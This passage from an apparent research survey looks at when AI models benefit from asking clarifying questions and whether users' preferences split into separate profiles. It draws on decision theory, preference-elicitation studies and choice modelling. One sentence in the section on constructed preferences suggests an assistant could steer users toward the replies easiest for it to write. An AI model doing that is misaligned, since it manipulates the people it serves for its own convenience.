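The value of asking is 0.762 × (1 − p), where p is the posterior probability of the more likely profile. If asking carries a penalty of 0.1, the assistant should ask only while p is below about 87%. The value also depends on how much the profiles differ. If the weights on length were +0.4 and −0.4 instead of +2 and −2, even an assistant with no cue would gain only 0.099 from the answer, which is less than the penalty, so it should never ask.

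This calculation needs a probability for each profile and an estimate of what the user wants under each one, so a system that asks still needs one of the models from the earlier sections. The system uses the model to predict what the user wants, and applies the rule to decide when that prediction is not good enough.

Users may also answer wrongly or misunderstand the question. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of assistants with stored preferences, derives a threshold for a system that acts on whatever answer it gets. The system should ask only if its chance of error without asking is greater than the penalty for asking plus the chance that the answer is wrong. If a cue and the user's answer are each right 90% of the time, asking doesn't help, even with no penalty. The answer changes what the assistant does only when it disagrees with the cue, and then each is equally likely to be right.

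By the same reasoning, a question can remove a lot of uncertainty and still be useless, because an answer has value only if it could change the reply. The system may have no idea whether a student is revising physics or chemistry, but finding out doesn't matter if the student wants a long explanation in both subjects.

### Questions that pay off only in sequence

Sometimes no single answer could change the decision, but several answers together could. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, dealt with this by treating the whole exchange as one decision problem. At each step, the system either asks another question or makes its final decision. It holds a probability distribution P over the user's possible utilities and updates it with Bayes' rule after every answer, allowing for a known rate of mistakes. The value of being in state P is the larger of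 two quantities:

- the expected utility of the best decision now
- the highest value, over all questions q, of −c(q) + γ Σ_r Pr(r | q, P) · V(P_r)

Here c(q) is the cost of asking question q, r is a possible answer, P_r is the updated distribution after that answer, and γ is a discount for delay. Because V appears on both sides of the equation, the value of one question includes the value of any later questions it makes worthwhile.

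In Boutilier's example, six outcomes are arranged in a ring. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes, but the system does not know which two. Each liked outcome is worth about 0.95 and each of the other four about 0.05. For every neighbouring pair, there is a decision that produces one or the other with equal probability. The system can instead choose a safe seventh outcome, which is certain to occur and worth about 0.75.

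If the system has to decide immediately, aiming at any one pair has an expected utility of 0.35, so the safe alternative, at 0.75, is best. If it first asks whether the user likes outcome 1 and the answer is yes, two pairs remain possible. Aiming at one of them has an expected utility of (0.95 + 0.50) / 2, or 0.725, which is still below that of the safe alternative. A "no" leaves four pairs and makes the gamble even worse. Each question on its own therefore has a value of zero, and a system that looks only one question ahead never asks. But two or three correct answers identify the pair and raise the expected utility from 0.75 to 0.95. Boutilier subtracts 0.02 per question, so asking the questions is clearly worthwhile.

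The method takes so much computation that Boutilier had to approximate the value function, and the resulting program sometimes got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. The questions were also awkward for people to answer. A typical one asked whether the user would rather have a given outcome for sure or take a gamble between the best and worst outcomes at stated odds.

### Language models that write their own questions

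Language models let systems ask questions in ordinary language. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes and then predict their judgments on new cases. The 388 participants each worked on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked open questions or yes-or-no questions, or invented examples for the person to judge. In other groups, people wrote a description of their preferences themselves or, for the articles, labelled existing examples.

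GPT-4's questions led to better final predictions than people's own descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better than the descriptions in all three subjects, although the groups of 20 to 30 people were too small to establish this for the subject of stolen bread. Participants found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less so. However, these were one-off interviews about a fixed subject, and participants were paid to take part.

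Assistants of that period rarely asked questions unless instructed to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that the training data were responsible. When raters compare two replies to a request, a complete answer looks better than a question, even if the answer rests on a guess about what the user meant. The question's benefit appears only in the next turn, which the raters never see.

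They addressed this by simulating that next turn. They took factual questions to which different annotators had given different correct answers, and treated each answer as what one possible user wanted. They scored a model's clarifying question by how many of these simulated users ended up with the right answer. If asking and answering directly satisfied equally many users, they preferred the direct answer, which works like a very small penalty for asking. This method improved the match with users' intended answers by 4% to 5% over training on ordinary comparisons in three small models, and improved the decision whether to ask by about 3%. The possible users in this method play the same role as the possible profiles of one user.

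### How well assistants decide whether to ask

*Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes clarifying behaviour as still scarce in practice. Experiments in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) suggest that more reasoning does not lead models to ask more often. On ambiguous factual questions, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few clarifying questions once its reasoning effort was set above "low", and other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers infer that the models spend the extra effort polishing an answer rather than considering whether they have understood the request.

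Their own method, REVOIR, has a language model estimate the value of asking explicitly:

1. The model proposes several descriptions of what the user might want and weights them by how well they fit the conversation.
2. It drafts some candidate questions. For each one, it simulates the user's answers under the different descriptions and updates the weights.
3. It estimates how good the best reply would be after each answer, and how good the best reply would be now.
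4. It subtracts the costs, and asks only if asking still comes out ahead.

In the tests on factual questions, messages had no penalty up to a word limit, after which the penalty rose steadily to 1 at twice the limit. A developer can therefore make the assistant more or less talkative by changing the word limit.

REVOIR answered ambiguous questions more accurately than models that decided for themselves when to ask. Two variants that asked questions to reduce uncertainty, whether or not the user's answer would improve the reply, were almost as accurate, but with GPT-5.4-mini they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

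The other test involved a simulated household robot that cooked for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of users unlike those in its examples. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without any examples of other users, REVOIR did about as well as a system that always asked, with an eleventh of the questions. The comparison favours REVOIR somewhat, because the competing methods had no incentive to ask fewer questions. Language models also simulated all the users, so the penalty for each question was a number the researchers chose rather than a measure of anyone's annoyance. Like the methods that Boutilier criticised, REVOIR looks only one question ahead.

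People seem to weigh similar considerations when deciding whether to ask each other. In an experiment reported in *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 118 people rated how likely they were to ask or to act when given an unclear instruction. Some possible mistakes were trivial, such as opening the wrong kitchen cabinet, and others were serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Adding a little uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, but adding more did not raise it further. Making the possible mistake more serious added only about 4 points. So people took both factors into account, but their willingness to ask was much closer to "ask if unsure" than it would be under the formula.

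### Fewer questions, but longer ones

M R and colleagues tested clarifying questions on real users. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to write descriptions for an image generator. Each training example began with a detailed description of a photograph. The researchers hid up to 15 of its details and turned the rest into a short request. The model could question a simulated user who knew the full description but revealed only what the model asked about. The model's reward was the share of hidden details it recovered.

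Training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2% when the model could ask one question per hidden detail. Without any questions, the model recovered about 14% both before and after training, so it had learned to ask better questions, not to guess better. When M R and colleagues let the trained models decide when to stop asking, they usually stopped too early, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points.

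In the preregistered study that followed, 76 people completed 456 rounds. In each round, a participant tried to reproduce a target photograph by writing a request and then answering questions for as long as they wished.

| Average per round | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Total words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Duration in seconds | 534 | 440 |
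| Gain in the image's similarity to the target | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained model produced a better image with fewer interruptions, but people had to read and write more. Some of the time saved may have been time spent waiting, because the trained model also generated less than half as much text, counting its hidden reasoning. The number of questions alone is a poor measure of the burden on a user. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), which limits how often assistants can interrupt, also considers how readable a question is and whether it seems justified.

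The study tested which questions to ask, but participants decided when to stop. They could also see the target throughout. Someone who wants help with an email has no finished email to consult, and may not yet know what it should look like.

### Stored memories with no single right answer

Assistants with long-term memory face a special case of the problem, because their notes about a user can contradict each other without any of them being false. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents 541 such cases, built around 40 invented people. In 193 of them, the person's preference depends on a context that the request does not mention. For example, one request is for the fastest way to reach a man called Greg with a work update, which depends on his current work situation. In another 121, the person keeps adopting and abandoning a habit. In the remaining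 227, sources conflict, such as a written policy and a verbal exception to it.

Simple rules cannot settle the cases that depend on context. If an assistant followed the majority of the stored memories, 28% of these cases would end in a tie, and the margin would be at most one memory in 71.5%. Even a large majority would show only which context had come up more often, not which one applies now.

Five language models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o, answered the requests after being given all the relevant memories. Two other models scored each reply from 0 to 4 on five qualities: noticing the conflict, explaining it, showing suitable confidence, asking for the missing information, and staying faithful to the memories. Context-dependent preferences were the easiest type, with an average total of almost 15 out of 20. Habits that came and went were the hardest, at between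 10 and 11.

Every model scored lowest on asking clarifying questions. In a balanced sample of 60 cases, one of the two judges gave the models an average of 3.27 for noticing the conflict but 1.54 for asking about it. The other judge gave 3.02 and 1.69. The models could usually describe the contradiction but often failed to ask the question that would have resolved it. The marking scheme accounts for some of this gap, since a reply that explains what to do in each context might serve the user well without asking anything.

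Yang and colleagues also tried policies that always ask, or always give a conditional answer, and found neither adequate for every conflict. In their alternative, the model first chooses one of six actions: commit to an answer, give a conditional one, ask, check with a source, postpone the decision, or suggest a trial that the user can reverse. Its instructions are to choose the least cautious action that the evidence justifies, and to be more cautious when a mistake would be serious. This informally weighs the value of asking against its drawbacks. The method improved the replies of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o, but made little overall difference to those of Gemini 3.1 Pro. No users, real or simulated, answered the models' questions, so the study measures whether a question was appropriate, not how much it helped.

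### Interruptions and corrections

The most obvious objection is that questions are annoying. People use an assistant to save effort, and having to answer "Is this for work?" before every reply takes effort. The timing of questions matters as well as their number. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which interruptions in the middle of a task led to slower work, more errors and more anxiety than interruptions at natural breaks. It also cites a study in which people rated robots that interrupted their human teammates as less usable.

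Supporters of asking can build this into the cost, making it higher for a user who is in the middle of something. A harder version of the objection is that the user can often correct a wrong guess more cheaply than they can answer a question. Suppose that the user corrects the assistant whenever it assumes the wrong profile, at a cost of k. Asking always costs c, but a correction is necessary only with probability 1 − p, so the assistant should reply first if

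(1 − p) · k < c

If the penalty for asking a question is 0.1 and the system has no cue, replying first is better as long as the penalty for a correction is less than 0.2. With a cue that is right 90% of the time, replying first is better as long as the correction penalty is less than 1, the entire value of the preferred reply. This is a strong argument against asking how long a chat message should be, because the user can correct the length by saying "shorter, please".

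Nguyen-Hien and colleagues included the possibility of corrections in their experiments with ambiguous questions. With a small Llama model, REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell, while it rose with every other method. Asking is still better where corrections come too late or never come. An assistant cannot take back an email sent to the user's manager in the wrong tone, and a user who is used to slightly unsuitable replies may stop complaining.

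### Questions that shape their answers

The formula for the value of asking assumes that the user already has a preference and that the question reveals it. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews two decades of evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering. In one experiment at a Las Vegas casino, people first chose between pairs of bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. In a typical pair, one bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average.

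People chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet then put a higher price on the other. Economists who suspected a flaw in such experiments repeated them with stronger incentives and clearer instructions, and still found these reversals. The reversals disappeared only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The best-supported explanation is that setting a price draws people's attention to the amounts of money, while choosing leads them to give more weight to the chance of winning.

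Something similar could easily happen with an assistant. "How many words would you like?" draws attention to length, and "How thorough should this be?" to completeness, so a user might answer the first with "100 words" and the second by asking for a full treatment. If neither answer is the true preference, the value of asking isn't well defined, because U(y) depends on how the assistant phrased the question. An assistant could even steer users towards the replies that are easiest for it to write.

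How serious this is depends on the decision. Slovic applies the constructive view to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. A user who has asked for short work emails a hundred times probably doesn't construct that preference afresh. Li, Tamkin and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4's questions influenced people's later judgments. For each test case, the share of people who said yes was about the same whether they had talked to GPT-4 or written their own description. This is reassuring, but the evidence is limited because the groups were small and shifts in opposite directions would cancel out.

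Where people do construct their preferences, there is still a case for asking, but with a different aim. Slovic quotes an argument that survey designers should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". On this view, a good question helps a person work out what they want by showing them the relevant considerations. An assistant might mention that a short email could leave the manager with questions, instead of just asking for a word count. That takes more of the user's time, so it suits a job application better than a routine reply.

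### Showing two drafts

Some people have a preference but cannot put it into words. In the experiment by Li, Tamkin and colleagues, people could recognise an acceptable email address more reliably than they could state the rule. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and later accepted one that ended in ".edu". People's written descriptions of acceptable addresses made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than they were with no information. Of the three kinds of questions, only asking people to judge invented examples gave a statistically significant improvement.

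An assistant can use this by writing a short and a long reply and letting the user pick. In the running example, the user then always gets the reply they prefer at that moment, so success rises to 1. Asking about the situation reaches only 0.881, because people do not always choose what their profile suggests. Compared with replying at once, offering two drafts raises success by 0.5 with no cue and by 0.195 with a cue that is right 90% of the time. With a penalty of 0.1, two drafts would be worthwhile in both cases, whereas the question was worthwhile only without a cue. This assumes that the user's departures from their profile reflect what they want on that occasion. If they are slips, two drafts gain no more than a correct answer to the question would.

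People often do the same for each other when there are few options. In another experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, 125 people imagined situations such as tending a bar where a customer asks what drinks there are. If they couldn't tell whether the customer wanted a cocktail or a soft drink, they tended to list everything when there were four drinks, but were more likely to ask when there were eight. Drafts also become impractical as the options multiply. Two versions of an email are quick to compare, but covering every combination of length, tone and detail would take eight drafts, even with only two settings for each.

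Asking the user to choose between drafts does not remove the problem of constructed preferences either. Slovic reports that the most important feature of the options carries more weight when people choose than when they set a value, and the order of the drafts or the addition of a third could also affect which one the user picks. But each choice gives the assistant a comparison made in a real situation, which is the kind of data that the models of profiles and continuous weights need.

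### Storing an answer with its context

A question is also easier to justify if one answer covers several replies. With a cue that is right 90% of the time, the value of asking is 0.076 for a single reply. If the answer applies to the next two replies, and the assistant would otherwise have learned nothing from the user between them, the value doubles to 0.152, which exceeds the 0.1 penalty for asking. A rule such as "short replies at work, long ones when I'm studying" could be useful for months if the assistant can recognise the two situations.

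The assistant has to store each answer with the contexts it covers. If a user asks for a short reply at the office but wants longer ones elsewhere, and the assistant records only "prefers short replies", it will do no better than guessing across the two settings. It may also not ask again, because it appears to have the answer already.

Existing memory systems often lose this information. Yang and colleagues had four of them extract notes from long series of conversations, and checked whether the notes contained everything needed to understand each conflict. Letta preserved the whole conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%. The notes often stayed on the right topic but left out the context, the time or the source that explained why two memories differed.

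Answers also go out of date, for example when the novice becomes an expert or the exams end. If the assistant stored each answer in the user's own words, with its date and context, it could treat several corrections in a row as a reason to ask again, and the user could see which old answer it was still following.

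## Can separate profiles be recovered from a person's choices?

An assistant that keeps a study profile and a work profile for the same user assumes that the user has both sets of preferences. The user with an exam and an office job picks the long reply half the time, but so does a group in which half the people always want long replies and half always want short ones. Whether choices can distinguish these cases depends on what else the data include.

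### How often two choices agree

Suppose three groups of people compare a long reply with a short one:

- **Fixed users** never change. Half of them have a weight of +2 on length and half have −2.
- **Switching users** have a weight of +2 in a random half of their sessions and −2 in the rest.
- **Indifferent users** have a weight of 0 and pick at random.

With one comparison per person, all three groups pick the long reply 50% of the time. Two comparisons from the same person are more informative. If the weight is the same both times, the two answers agree with probability 0.881² + 0.119², or 79%. If its sign has changed, they agree with probability 2 × 0.881 × 0.119, or 21%. Switching users are equally likely to have the same weight or the opposite one in another session, so their answers from two different sessions agree half the time.

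| Group | Long replies chosen | Agreement within a session | Agreement between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed users | 50% | 79% | 79% |
| Switching users | 50% | 79% | 50% |
| Indifferent users | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An analyst needs user identifiers to calculate any of the agreement rates. Agreement within sessions separates indifferent users from the others, and agreement between sessions separates fixed users from switching ones. Records of the context distinguish switching users more clearly, because they would agree with themselves 79% of the time across two study sessions but only 21% of the time across a study session and a work session. Repeating the same comparison also helps, since a user can answer two different comparisons differently just because the replies differ.

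With weights this strong, about 21 pairs of choices give an 80% chance of distinguishing 79% agreement from 50% at the 5% significance level. With weights of +0.4 and −0.4, agreement is only 51.9%, and the same test requires about 5,200 pairs.

Two sessions per person are not always enough to tell whether some users never switch profiles or all of them do. Suppose 68% of users show the same profile in both sessions. This could happen if 36% of users never switch and the rest are equally likely to be studying or not in each session. It could also happen if everyone switches, but half of them are studying in 80% of their sessions and the other half in 20%. The analyst has to follow each person over more sessions to tell these populations apart.

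### What preference datasets leave out

Many collections of comparisons don't record who made each one. MiCRo learned its reward heads from comparisons like these, so the heads could represent kinds of people, modes of one person or features of the requests. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) used two datasets with several annotations per item, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref identifies its annotators but HelpSteer2 doesn't, so the researchers used each annotation's index as a stand-in for the person, which they acknowledge may add noise.

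In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) fitted a mixed logit to about 115,000 votes from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. The estimates imply that 9% of users prefer shorter responses and that 42% prefer a response without a table to an otherwise identical one with a table. In simulations, a system that chose among ten models' responses using only the prompt beat the best single model 54% of the time, and one that also used the user's tastes did so 65% of the time.

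However, the model treats every vote as if it came from a different person, so the same estimates would fit if everybody preferred shorter responses on 9% of occasions. Arena does link some votes to the same voter, but mostly within one sitting, where users with fixed preferences look the same as users whose preferences switch. Fradkin and colleagues say that they cannot separate lasting differences between users from changes within a user, and that their simulations assume the differences last.

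Forced choices add another ambiguity. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether disagreement in two-option data reflects lasting differences, judgments that a two-way choice cannot express, or both. Someone who thinks two replies are equally good still has to pick one, and in the totals they appear to prefer each one half the time.

Even with repeated choices, it is hard to separate variation within one person's tastes from variation between people. Hess and Train simulated 31 forms of taste variation, with several versions of each dataset, and ran more than 16,000 mixed logit estimations. When tastes varied only between people, every method captured the variation if the sample was large enough. When tastes also varied from one choice to the next, the methods became much less reliable at distinguishing the two kinds of variation. Only the most computationally intensive method captured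 both adequately, and it took a very long time to run. Hess and Train also found that taste variation is hard to recover when each person makes only one choice, and they suggest that these models may need more data than analysts usually assume.

### When different mixtures predict the same choices

A model is identifiable if no two different versions of it predict the same choice probabilities for every possible question. If a model is not identifiable, even an infinite amount of data leaves more than one possible answer.

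Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that one two-option choice per person does not identify the distribution of preference weights. In their proof, half the people have weights β and half have −β. Whatever the difference d between the features of the two replies, the share choosing the first is

0.5 × σ(β·d) + 0.5 × σ(−β·d) = 0.5

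because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). The result is the same for every β, including zero, so opposed groups and indifferent people produce identical data.

The problem also arises when the split is uneven. Suppose 70% of users have a weight of +2 on length and 30% have −2. For any difference in length d, the share choosing the longer reply is 0.7 × σ(2d) + 0.3 × σ(−2d), which simplifies to 0.3 + 0.4 × σ(2d). If instead 40% have a weight of +2 and 60% don't care about length, the share is 0.4 × σ(2d) + 0.6 × 0.5, which is the same expression. A developer could not tell from these shares whether 30% of users want short replies or none do.

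Profiles with nearly opposite weights are almost as hard to recover in practice as exact opposites. With an even split between weights of +2 and −1.9, the predictions are within one percentage point of those from a single logit with a weight of 0.022, for any length difference up to 2.

#### Why a third option helps

Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues to show that choices among three or more options can solve this problem. If everyone has the same weights, the logit model implies that a third option takes choices from the other two in proportion to their shares. In a mixed population, it takes disproportionately more from the options that appeal to the same people, which reveals the mixture. The table adds a medium reply, halfway between the other two, to the example above.

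| Population | Long, when the only alternative is short | Short, of three | Medium, of three | Long, of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% with weight +2, 30% with −2 | 65.2% | 26.3% | 24.5% | 49.3% |
| 40% with weight +2, 60% indifferent | 65.2% | 23.6% | 29.8% | 46.6% |

The theorem requires that extreme weights be rare enough, that the features vary freely around zero, and that people's weights be independent of the options they see. An assistant would break the last condition if it already wrote longer replies to study requests. The theorem also assumes the logit formula, but people may favour a medium reply simply because it is a compromise. That would raise that reply's share of choices and could hide the mixture.

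Related results depend on the exact model and data. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) studies a probit model, in which the utilities of the options follow a joint normal distribution and can be correlated. Choices of the best of three options are necessary and sufficient to recover this model. But *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) shows that when each option has its own score in each profile, choices among three options can identify a mixture of two profiles if their shares are equal, but not if the shares are arbitrary.

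Chidambaram and colleagues tested their result on simulated people, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person made one choice among phrases that might describe them. The researchers then used the EM method to train a small set of language models and recorded how accurately the best model in the set predicted the choices of each personality.

| Training data | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
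|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Choices among three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option helped with the opposed personalities, but most of the gap to known personalities remained. Even if profiles can be recovered from unlimited data, they may not be recovered well from a real dataset.

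#### Whose profiles they are

Three-way choices from anonymous people still don't show whether preferences vary between people or within them. In both the fixed group and the switching group, half of all choices come from a weight of +2 and half from −2, so the two groups also choose among three replies at the same rates. The theorem lets an analyst recover how weights are distributed across choices, but the analyst still needs several sessions per person to tell the two kinds of variation apart.

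Several two-option choices from one person also solve the original problem. Chidambaram and colleagues show that varied comparisons determine a user's weights if there are at least as many comparisons as weights and the user's exact choice probabilities are known. They consider this impractical for realistic reward models, which have very many parameters. They also assume that the user has only one set of weights. For someone who switches between profiles, the comparisons would have to be varied enough within each profile, and the analyst would have to work out which comparisons come from the same profile.

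### Enough profiles can explain any choices

Analysts can always explain a person's choices if they may add as many profiles as they like. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) prove a precise version of this in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*. They consider someone who picks one option from every possible menu, and ask how many rankings are needed to explain the choices if a different ranking may apply to each menu.

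Their first example is a diner who chooses chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking fits both choices, but two rankings can, with one for menus that include frog's legs and one for menus that don't. This explanation is attractive because frog's legs might be a sign of a good kitchen, where the steak is more likely to be good.

With N options, however, N − 1 rankings can explain any behaviour. Let b be an option that the person does not pick from the full menu. For each other option a, take a ranking that puts a first and b second. Whenever the person picks some a, the ranking with a at the top explains it. Whenever they pick b, at least one option is missing from the menu, and the ranking that puts the missing option first has b as its best available choice. Kalai and colleagues also show that, as N grows, the share of possible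 behaviours that need fewer than N − 1 rankings falls to zero. They conclude that an explanation with several rankings is more meaningful when it needs fewer of them.

The number of rankings is still a crude measure of simplicity. Someone who always picks the second-longest reply follows one simple rule, but it takes three rankings to explain their choices among eight lengths. For someone who always picks the middle length, it takes more than 40 rankings to explain their choices among 100 lengths. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the diner's two rankings are convincing partly because it is easy to say when each applies. The same test is useful for an assistant. "Long when studying, short at work" is a better explanation than two profiles that alternate for no visible reason, even though the number of profiles is the same.

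### Choosing the number of profiles

Latent class models need a similar restraint. If an analyst can assign each choice to whichever profile suits it, two profiles with large opposite weights on length will fit any record of long and short choices perfectly. The likelihood limits this by averaging over profiles, but adding a profile still never makes the best fit worse. Analysts therefore use criteria such as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

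BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of choices and L is the likelihood. The analyst picks the model with the lowest value. The Akaike information criterion, also common, replaces ln n with 2, so it tends to allow more profiles in all but the smallest datasets.

In the running example, a single-profile model has one parameter, the weight on length, while a two-profile model has two weights and a share. If each session contains three choices, the two-profile model raises ln L by about 0.42 per session on average, so BIC starts to favour it after about eight sessions. With weights of +0.4 and −0.4, this takes about 4,300 sessions. If each session contains only one choice, the second profile does not improve the expected fit, and BIC should keep favouring a single profile however long the record grows, even though the user has two.

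Evidence that favours two profiles over one does not prove that there are exactly two, or that the profiles are distinct. If weights vary smoothly, several profiles may still approximate them better than one does. Chidambaram and colleagues treat the number of groups as a setting to tune, and say that real preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum.

#### Classes that look meaningful

A class can fit the data well and still mislead analysts about what distinguishes its members. Some analysts use latent classes to find people who decide in different ways, for example by ignoring some features, and report large groups of them. Hancock and Hess (2021), in *What is really uncovered by mixing different model structures*, examined whether such groups might differ only in how much weight they give each feature. A class that appears to "ignore price" could contain people who care little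 about price.

Hancock and Hess compared latent class models with model averaging, which estimates each model separately and only then combines the results. Model averaging correctly recovered how they had generated several simulated datasets. In one of two surveys of real people, it greatly reduced the apparent differences in how people decided. The other survey showed clear evidence of differences in both decision rules and weights. They conclude that differences in weights could be the main reason models with several decision processes fit better. A developer who finds a "skims everything" profile should likewise check whether a smaller weight on detail would explain the same choices.

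### Repeated judgments by the same people

The most direct evidence would come from people who repeat the same comparisons in known contexts, but few datasets include repeated comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 68% agreement on retest, but this estimate is imprecise. Even if the comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 79%. The study also did not repeat comparisons within a session, so its result cannot distinguish switching between profiles from ordinary inconsistency.

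Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot replies, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, the scores differed by at least that much in 240 of 673 pairs (36%), although some of those prompts deserved different ratings. When the PluriHarms prompts had equivalent meanings, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of pairs and more than 30 points apart in 17%.

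They then classified 44 PRISM cases in which a person had rated an identical reply differently. They judged that 25 showed no real preference and 14 showed preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Only one case seemed to reflect a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions do not apply to ratings in general, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. They also based the classification on what the items were about and had no record of the raters' situations. Someone who wanted a neutral answer for a school assignment and a frank one for a chat with friends could give the same two ratings.

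People's explanations of their choices may not reveal whether they have separate profiles. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 annotators picked the better of two AI responses, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped their choice for the other response. The annotators failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. Some justified the response they had rejected, while others gave reasons that matched their original choice without noticing the swap. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that a profile exists, though the experiment does not show that the original choices were random.

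### Rankings of language models by 115 people

Chatbot Arena provides a longer record of real choices. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) studied 115 of the dataset's 13,383 users, each of whom had voted in at least 25 comparisons. They ranked up to 20 language models separately for each user, then measured the correlation between each user's ranking and the ranking from all users, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

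With Bradley-Terry scores, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users had correlations below 0.1. With Elo ratings, a system from chess that adjusts scores after each vote, the average was 0.43. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that overall rankings do not reflect most users' preferences.

Random error could account for much of the gap. The users submitted 59 different queries on average, so a typical user with one vote per query would see each of 20 models only about six times. Even if everyone had the same preferences, and the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 on the logit scale, scores based on six votes would have an average correlation with the true ranking of at most about 0.6. The difference between the two methods also suggests that the Bradley-Terry figure greatly exaggerates users' disagreement. Each user's Elo ratings start out equal and change only with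 that user's votes, so the correlation of 0.43 must come from the users' own choices rather than from the smoothing towards the overall ranking that Gârbacea and colleagues suggest.

Some of the differences seem systematic. A neural network given each user's topics and writing style predicted that user's Elo ratings with 35% less error than a baseline that used other users' average ratings. For Bradley-Terry scores, the reduction was 12%. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers tested on only 18 users and chose the networks by their performance on those same users.

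But a user's topics are also part of the context. Someone who mostly asks about code mostly reveals which models they like for code, and may rank the models quite differently when writing a speech. An apparent difference between two people may therefore be a difference between their tasks. The study also sorted users into three clusters, but these describe how people write their queries, not which replies they prefer. The researchers chose the number of clusters with silhouette analysis, which measures how much closer each user is to their own cluster than to the next one. That method needs at least two clusters, so it cannot show that there is only one.

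A better test using the same votes would split each user's votes at random and check whether the two halves produce similar rankings, which would show how much of a ranking is noise. If random halves agreed well but halves split by topic did not, that would be evidence that individual users' preferences change with the task. But with six votes per model, most of these users' records are probably too short for either comparison.

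## Do distinct profiles or continuous weights predict better?

A system can use profiles if they help it predict the user's next choice, even without proof that the user really has them. Profiles and continuous weights often lead to the same predictions. In an ordinary study session, for instance, both can give the user a weight of +2 on length. Their predictions differ in situations that involve two sets of preferences at once, such as revising for an exam at the office.

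### Averaging probabilities or averaging rewards

Suppose a reward model has two heads with equal weight. For a certain pair of replies, one head scores the first reply 6 points higher than the second, and the other scores it 2 points lower. A weighted sum of rewards, as in ArmoRM, averages the scores and then applies the logistic function:

σ(0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2)) = σ(2) = 0.881

A mixture of profiles, such as MiCRo, applies the function to each head and then averages the probabilities:

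0.5 × σ(6) + 0.5 × σ(−2) = 0.5 × 0.998 + 0.5 × 0.119 = 0.558

A strong preference in one head can outweigh a weak one in the other in the weighted sum, whereas the mixture caps each head's contribution at its weight. If the first head's lead grew from 6 points to 60, the weighted sum would predict the first reply with near certainty, but the mixture would give it a probability of only 0.560.

Whether to add up rewards or average probabilities depends on how the person decides. Adding up rewards fits someone who weighs detail against brevity within a single choice. If someone instead has a study profile and a work profile, and only one is active at a time, they never make that trade-off. Averaging the two profiles' probabilities then reflects an observer's uncertainty about which profile is active.

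Averaging rewards is also harder when the heads stand for different people. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that developers cannot learn a population's average reward from anonymous comparisons. In the example above, the average difference in reward is 2, and the first reply wins 55.8% of comparisons. It would win the same share if everyone preferred it by a difference of only 0.235.

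### When a medium reply is the best or worst guess

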